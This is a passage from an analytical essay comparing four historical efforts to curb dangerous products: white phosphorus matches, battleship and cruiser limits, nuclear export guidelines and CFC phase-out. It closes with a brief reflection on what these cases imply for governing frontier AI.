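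The Diamond Match Company held the American patent on the sesquisulphide match, so a ban on white phosphorus matches would have left its competitors dependent on the company. President Taft publicly asked the company to give up the patent, and it did so in January 1911. The next year Congress imposed a tax of 2 cents per hundred on white phosphorus matches made after 1 July 1913. That came to 10 cents on a box of 500, more than the matches were worth. Congress also banned importing and exporting them.

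The tax gave the government a ready-made way to check compliance. The *White Phosphorus Matches* chapter of the federal tax laws required manufacturers to register, post bonds, keep books and put stamps on the packets. Elsewhere, factory inspectors could look for white phosphorus, and a chemist could detect it in a finished match.

American firms stopped making white phosphorus matches, and phossy jaw largely disappeared from the industry. *Matchmakers' "phossy jaw" eradicated* (1996) credits the campaign for a tax on the matches and the existence of a safe substitute, without which the tax would have been much harder to pass. Workers were still exposed in countries that joined late and in making products the rules didn't cover. American fireworks workers, for example, were still getting the disease in the 1920s.

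### Battleships, cruisers and a lobbyist

The naval powers had a much harder choice, because a country that gave up a warship had no harmless substitute for it. After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were planning fleets that all three would struggle to pay for, but their shipyards wanted the orders.

At a conference in Washington in November 1921, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, named the ships he wanted the American, British and Japanese navies to scrap. The treaty signed the following February limited battleship tonnage in the ratio 5 for the United States, 5 for Britain, 3 for Japan and 1.75 each for France and Italy. It also stopped most new battleship construction for ten years.

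Japan had held out for 70% of the American total instead of 60%. But American codebreakers were reading its telegrams and learned that its government would accept 60% if necessary, so Hughes could safely refuse to offer more. This fits Fearon's argument that delay often occurs because neither side knows how little the other would accept.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had no inspectors, but a navy could hardly add a battleship in secret, because each one took years to build in a yard that foreign naval attachés could watch. The limits on battleship numbers held until the treaty expired at the end of 1936. Tonnage was harder to judge from outside, and several Italian and Japanese cruisers were well over the permitted 10,000 tons.

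More seriously, the treaty did not limit the number of cruisers, and navies soon began building them to the maximum size allowed. President Coolidge called another conference, in Geneva in June 1927, to extend the limits to smaller ships. France and Italy declined to take part. The United States, Britain and Japan gave up after about six weeks.

Two years later a lobbyist named William Shearer sued three American shipbuilding companies for $257,655 in unpaid fees. He said he had worked to "break up" the conference and that the companies had already paid him $25,000, according to Time's *Arson*. The Senate opened an investigation. The president of the New York Shipbuilding Corporation testified that his company, Bethlehem and Newport News had paid Shearer about $46,750 in all, according to *Big Navies*, a report in New Zealand's newspaper archive, Papers Past. One of the cruisers Congress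 approved in 1929 cost about $17 million, so Shearer's fees would have been small compared with the value of the orders if he had really secured them.

Shearer certainly tried to make agreement harder. Time's *Lobbyist Shearer* describes him spreading misleading figures in Geneva for six weeks and taking credit when the conference failed. According to the Poverty Bay Herald's *U.S. Naval Scandal* (1929), Drew Pearson, a reporter who was there, told the Senate that Shearer was often with the naval experts and was a real influence against goodwill between the two countries.

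William Bridgeman, who had led the British delegation, complained that propagandists had deliberately misrepresented his statement that Britain accepted American claims to an equal navy (Papers Past's *Against Britain*). He had some motive to blame an outsider, since his own negotiations had failed.

Shearer's boasts are poor evidence too, because he made them while trying to collect his fees. He testified that he did not claim to have broken up the conference and that no American delegate had wanted it to fail, according to Papers Past's *Naval Propagandist*. Papers Past's *Big Navy Propaganda* reports that Charles Schwab, chairman of the shipbuilder Bethlehem, also called hiring him "most unwise" and said he had learned of it only many months later.

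The governments' disagreement was large enough to explain the failure without him. Britain wanted 70 cruisers, most of them small, to protect its trade routes. They would total about 560,000 tons if 15 were 10,000 tons each and the other 55 were 7,500. The Americans first proposed a limit of 250,000 to 300,000 tons for each country. They wanted large cruisers with 8-inch guns because they had few overseas bases. Lord Robert Cecil, another British delegate, resigned from the cabinet afterwards because he thought his own government had refused a reasonable compromise.

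Later events also suggest that Shearer mattered little. Prime Minister Ramsay MacDonald reduced Britain's demand to 50 cruisers, and he and President Hoover settled most of the dispute before a new conference met in London in 1930. The resulting treaty allowed Britain 339,000 tons of cruisers and the United States 323,500. Shearer's exposure may have made agreement slightly easier, but the shipyards still wanted orders in 1930, and the main change was in what the governments would accept.

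Shearer may have had more effect in Washington, because a Congress already suspicious of a foreign rival is easier to persuade than two delegations whose countries need different fleets. In a letter to the president of Newport News, he claimed that a secret British document he had obtained had influenced the Senate's vote on 15 new cruisers, according to Papers Past's *American Shipbuilders*, but this was another boast to a client.

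Fearon's argument fits Geneva fairly well. A cruiser could serve for twenty years, so each navy expected to live with the ratio for a long time. The United States could also hold out, since it was richer than Britain and could outbuild it. But neither government's discount rate is known, and admirals with incompatible war plans might have deadlocked even if they had cared only about the next five years.

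Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty. Its leaders had come to see the ratios as an obstacle to expansion in Asia. The other powers could respond only by building more ships.

### Nuclear plants for sale

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. The United States had provided the reactor's heavy water. Henry Kissinger, then secretary of state, admitted to Canada's foreign minister that American safeguards had been "lousy" too, according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014).

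The greatest danger came from enrichment plants, which concentrate the useful part of uranium, and reprocessing plants, which separate plutonium from used fuel. Either can serve a civilian power programme or make material for a bomb. Supplier governments had a long-term interest in keeping such plants from spreading to more countries, but their reactor manufacturers wanted to sell them. A supplier that refused might lose the whole order to a competitor.

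Brazil's case shows how this competition worked. The American company Westinghouse was already building a reactor there, but Brazil had failed to obtain the sensitive technology it wanted with the sale. In June 1974 the US Atomic Energy Commission also withdrew its promise to supply future fuel for the reactor. According to the Wilson Center's *Brazil's 1975 Nuclear Agreement with West Germany*, Brazilian officials concluded that they couldn't rely on the United States and needed to be able to enrich uranium themselves.

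The West German company Kraftwerk Union offered what Westinghouse could not, although its basic reactor design came from Westinghouse under a licence that had ended in 1970, when the two became rivals (Gall 1976). In March 1975 the United States asked that all pending sales of sensitive plants be delayed until suppliers had discussed a common policy. West Germany replied that it had obtained the best terms it could from Brazil and doubted that suppliers would ever agree, according to the State Department's *Telegram 66020 From the Department of State to the Embassy*.

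West Germany signed the deal on 27 June. It covered eight reactors over 15 years, along with enrichment and other fuel technology, and was worth about 12 billion marks. In *From Bonn with love*, Bandarra (2021) argues that domestic interests mattered most to the government. It wanted to strengthen its coalition, win a larger share of the reactor market and find a customer for an experimental enrichment method called the jet nozzle.

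Both countries had preferred gas centrifuges to the jet nozzle, but West Germany had developed the centrifuges jointly with Britain and the Netherlands, and its partners vetoed the export. The veto kept the more useful technology out of the sale, which American diplomats could not stop.

### The suppliers' agreement

Kissinger's officials had meanwhile begun to organise a group of nuclear suppliers, but its success depended on France. France had not signed the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. The other suppliers feared France would undercut them by selling without safeguards. West Germany would join only if all the important suppliers did, and Japan was unlikely to join without France.

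French diplomats didn't want to join a "cartel" of countries that already had nuclear technology. They asked that the group decide by consensus, keep its meetings confidential and leave existing contracts alone. Kissinger accepted, and seven governments met in London in April 1975. In Fearon's terms, France got most of what it asked for because the others could not exclude it and it did not need an agreement.

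Canada pressed for a rule requiring buyers to open all their nuclear sites, including those they had built themselves, to inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). France refused, and the suppliers settled for safeguards on their exports and on plants that used the same technology. This compromise made agreement quick. The guidelines were ready by that autumn, while a stricter set might have taken years.

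Fifteen governments sent guidelines for nuclear exports to the IAEA in January 1978, and the agency published them the next month. The governments wrote of removing safeguards "from the field of commercial competition" (IAEA, *Communication Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines for the Export*, 1978). Suppliers would sell items on an agreed list only under IAEA safeguards and only if the buyer promised not to use them for explosives. The buyer of an enrichment plant could not use it to enrich uranium above 20% without the supplier's consent.

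If every government kept to the guidelines, a reactor company could no longer win an order by offering weaker safeguards than its rivals. For the most dangerous plants, however, the guidelines said only that suppliers should "exercise restraint". The guidelines were not a treaty, and Belgium, Japan and Switzerland said they still lacked the laws to apply them in full.

IAEA inspectors checked the nuclear material in plants under safeguards. Nobody had similar access to a supplier government's export decisions, so other governments relied on intelligence and on what that government told them.

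### What the guidelines caught and missed

The rule about existing contracts exempted the two sales that worried the United States most, the sale to Brazil and a French contract to build a reprocessing plant at Chashma in Pakistan, so other governments had to deal with each separately. By early 1977 France was willing to cancel its sale, while West Germany and Brazil were resisting, according to a British file in NonProArchive's *Pages 56-59 from FCO 66927* (2023).

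France withdrew from Pakistan's reprocessing plant project in 1978 because it feared that Pakistan would use the plant for weapons, according to Dawn's *US lobbied to stop Pakistan nuclear drive*. An outside observer would have had trouble telling whether France had stopped. That September it refused to announce the cancellation publicly (the Wilson Center's *Smith-Jacomet Meeting* (1978)). In November French civil engineers were still working at the site, though they were keeping their government informed (the Wilson Center's *Pakistan Reprocessing Plant* (1978)).

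The plant remained an "empty shell" for decades, according to one report cited by the National Security Archive. But Pakistan was also working on enrichment. The engineer A. Q. Khan had taken centrifuge designs from the Netherlands, and Pakistani buyers ordered the parts from ordinary Western manufacturers. The guidelines covered complete centrifuge technology but not dual-use equipment, which also has civilian uses. In 1978, British officials discovered that Pakistan was buying inverters, which control the power supply to centrifuges.

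The United States and Britain then ran a secret campaign to persuade other governments to block these "gray area" sales, as the Wilson Center's *U.S. and British Combined to Delay Pakistani Nuclear Weapons Program in 1978-1981* describes. American officials hoped to delay the programme and make it more expensive even if they couldn't stop it. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and Khan's network sold technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

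The Brazilian sale mostly collapsed because of high costs and technical failures. Only one of the eight reactors has entered service, in 2000, and the jet nozzle never worked commercially. Brazil's navy secretly developed its own centrifuges instead, which the government revealed in 1987. Brazil did not build a bomb, but its return to civilian rule and improving relations with Argentina had more to do with that than the suppliers did.

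The group stopped meeting in 1978 because its members disagreed about whether to require inspections of all of a buyer's sites. They resumed meeting only after the Gulf War of 1990–91 revealed how much equipment Iraq had bought for a weapons programme. They then adopted that requirement, which Canada had wanted in 1975, and a list of dual-use goods. In 2008 they exempted India, whose test had led to the group's creation, from the inspection requirement.

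The Nuclear Suppliers Group has maintained its rules for half a century. It had 48 voluntary members by 2022, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) at a Glance* (2022), and Brazil is now one of them.

### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, stable chemicals that manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators, foam and cleaning fluids. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which protects people from ultraviolet light. CFCs can stay in the air for decades, so governments had to act long before they would see most of the benefit.

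The United States had a strong reason to cut CFCs if it counted benefits in the distant future. Its environmental agency estimated that the cuts would cost the country about $21 billion and bring benefits of about $1.4 trillion even if no other country joined, mostly by preventing skin cancer deaths over more than a century. If other countries took part, the estimated benefits rose to about $3.6 trillion. These totals depend heavily on how the agency valued those future lives, but the costs would have to be far higher to exceed the benefits.

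DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, fought early regulation. It promised in the 1970s to stop production if reputable evidence showed a danger to health, but argued for years that the evidence wasn't good enough. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. DuPont cut back its research on substitutes a few years later, when further rules seemed unlikely.

Governments first tried to negotiate limits on CFCs in the early 1980s and reached a stalemate of the kind Fearon describes. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries proposed a worldwide ban on CFC spray cans, most of which they had already banned at home. The European Community proposed a cap on production capacity, which would have cost it little because its factories had spare capacity. Each side wanted the other to make most of the changes. In 1985 they signed a convention in Vienna that promised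 research and further talks but set no limits.

In May 1985, British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In September 1986 DuPont said it would support an international limit on CFCs. It still didn't accept that CFCs had caused the hole, but it faced the prospect of American rules that wouldn't apply to its European competitors. CFCs also brought in only about 2% of its revenue, so it could survive without them.

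DuPont had reason to think it could profit from the change. It believed it could bring substitutes to market within about five years, but they would cost several times as much as CFCs, and few customers would buy them until CFCs were limited. This doesn't prove that DuPont planned the treaty for profit. As late as March 1988, its chairman told senators that the science did not justify drastic cuts. Later that month, a scientific panel reported ozone losses over populated northern areas, and within days DuPont promised to stop making CFCs entirely.

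The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s and gave developing countries ten more years. In 1990 governments agreed to eliminate the chemicals, and richer countries created a fund to pay for poorer ones to switch. China and India joined soon afterwards.

The protocol also gave countries a reason to join. Members could not import CFCs from non-members, and later they could not export CFCs to non-members or import products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, from them. A factory in a non-member country would therefore lose customers each time another country joined. The protocol took effect only after at least 11 countries, together accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it, so the first members did not have to cut back while most of their competitors carried on. Every member of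 the United Nations has since joined.

Each government reports how much of the chemicals it produces, imports and exports. Scientists also measure the chemicals in the air, which provides a check that no government controls. In 2018 Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of one of them, CFC-11, had risen since 2012, although production had supposedly ended. The next year Rigby and colleagues traced much of the increase to eastern China. Chinese officials tightened enforcement, and by 2019 emissions had fallen sharply.

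About five years passed between the start of the increase and its discovery. In the Fearon example above, a lag that long would tempt a state that discounts at 10% to cheat, but not one that discounts at 5%. Here, however, illegal factories did the cheating, and they had more to gain from it than the Chinese government did. Smugglers had also exploited the treaty in the 1990s, by passing off new CFCs as recycled ones.

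Countries have eliminated about 99% of their use of the chemicals controlled by the Montreal Protocol. The amount of CFC-11 in the air is about a fifth below its early-1990s peak. According to a 2022 United Nations assessment, the ozone layer should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and about 2066 over Antarctica. Many manufacturers switched to hydrofluorocarbons, which don't deplete the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, so governments agreed in 2016 to reduce those too.

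### Comparing the four cases

| | Substitute | Producers | How others could check | Military value | What leaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches | Good and affordable from about 1898 | Many firms in many countries | Chemical tests, factory and customs inspection | None | Late joiners, fireworks |
| Battleships | None, but cruisers could do some of the work | Five main navies | Years of visible construction | Very high | Cruisers, overweight ships |
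| Nuclear plants | Imported fuel, if suppliers were reliable | Seven supplier states at first | Inspection of declared sites, intelligence | Very high | Dual-use parts, stolen designs |
| CFCs | On the way when states agreed | A few large chemical companies | Trade reports, measurements of the air | Low | Smuggling, illegal factories |

The two agreements that nearly ended a dangerous product both dealt with a product that had a substitute, and both met little military opposition. Four cases are too few to show which factor mattered more, but the substitutes clearly changed what the firms wanted. Bryant & May, Diamond and DuPont each owned a safer product or expected to develop one, and a ban on the old product would help them sell it. American shipbuilders had no substitute for cruisers to sell.

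A substitute also has to be available to competitors and customers. Diamond's patent on the substitute held up an American law until the company gave up the patent. Imported nuclear fuel could have spared Brazil the expense of an enrichment plant, but the United States made that supply look unreliable just before asking Brazil to depend on it.

Negotiations were easier with few producers, but each producer had more power to block them. Seven nuclear suppliers could meet quietly, and France could set the terms because the others needed it to take part. The match convention involved far more manufacturers, but its members could go ahead without Japan because each could block imports of poisonous matches. Members of the Montreal Protocol also used access to their markets to get other countries to join.

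Good verification was not enough to sustain limits on technology with high military value. Navies could count each other's battleships almost perfectly, and the treaty limiting them still ended when Japan decided it wanted a larger fleet. But verification did determine what governments could agree to limit. They controlled battleships and complete nuclear plants, which were large and easy to identify, and the competition moved to cruisers and centrifuge parts.

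Frontier AI has few leading developers, as the CFC industry did, but governments also want it for their armed forces. A training run is much harder to detect than a battleship, which may be one reason the US–China talks on AI began with a channel for reporting incidents instead of a limit. A developer that gives up a more capable model has no equivalent to sell in its place. Safety research could change that if it produced a way to train models that are about as useful, much easier to control and only slightly more expensive.
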